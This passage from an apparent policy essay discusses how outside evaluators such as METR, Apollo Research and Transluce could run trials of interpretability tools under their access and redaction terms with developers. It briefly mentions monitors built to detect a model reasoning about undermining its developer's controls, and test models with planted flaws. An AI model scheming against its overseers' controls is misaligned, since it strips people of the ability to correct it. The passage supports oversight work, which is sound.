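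The result of any trial also becomes less reliable as models change. Researchers could repeat a small paired trial on each new generation, with the same rules and kinds of flaw. They would need to update the behavioural tests as well as the interpretability tool, because better tests can make a tool redundant even if it works as well as before. If the tool still improved decisions beyond what the updated tests allowed over several generations, a developer would have more reason to rely on it for the next one. But a new training method could still make the tool fail without warning.

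### Who could run it?

A developer's own researchers have the models and the tools, but they have an interest in the result. Outside evaluators have recently gained some of the access they would need to run the trial. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company has started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

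METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain predefined categories, and Anthropic decides what falls into them.

The first major report under this arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used that power to remove most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. If a trial of an interpretability tool were redacted in the same way, readers might learn that the tool helped, but not by how much or on which kinds of model.

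In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

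Goodfire has the most relevant expertise, since its interpretability researchers will examine the internals of OpenAI's models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, though it plans to publish some. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire develops interpretability tools, so it would be a good choice to supply the outputs for a trial but a poor one to judge whether they helped.

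Apollo Research could take on the judging. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. One of the team's questions is whether monitors could detect a model's reasoning about undermining its developer's controls. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

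Under another of these terms, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could be a problem for a trial of how staff make decisions, which depends on what those staff say and do. Recording their decisions in a fixed format, on models with known flaws, might count as establishing the result independently, but Apollo and OpenAI would have to agree on that beforehand.

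Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. It describes a six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December 2026. Transluce accepts no payment for the study. Its staff can use some of their own tools and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Any trial it wanted to publish would therefore have to use released models, or versions of them with planted flaws. Six weeks is probably too short to prepare such a trial, but Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

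These arrangements give evaluators more freedom than some earlier ones. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published (METR, 2026). But the assessments announced so far focus on models, tests and monitors, and none appears to include a trial of how staff use the evidence.

An evaluator running such a study should publish the protocol before collecting any data, and get the developer's written agreement that certain results will be public whatever they are. At a minimum, these should include the number of models in each group, the rates of both kinds of error, and the average loss per decision. None of those figures would reveal how to build a better model. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication.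 That delay is sensible for a security flaw, but a developer could also use it to improve a tool that had just failed its trial. Publishing the protocol early would guard against this, because readers would know which version the evaluator had tested.
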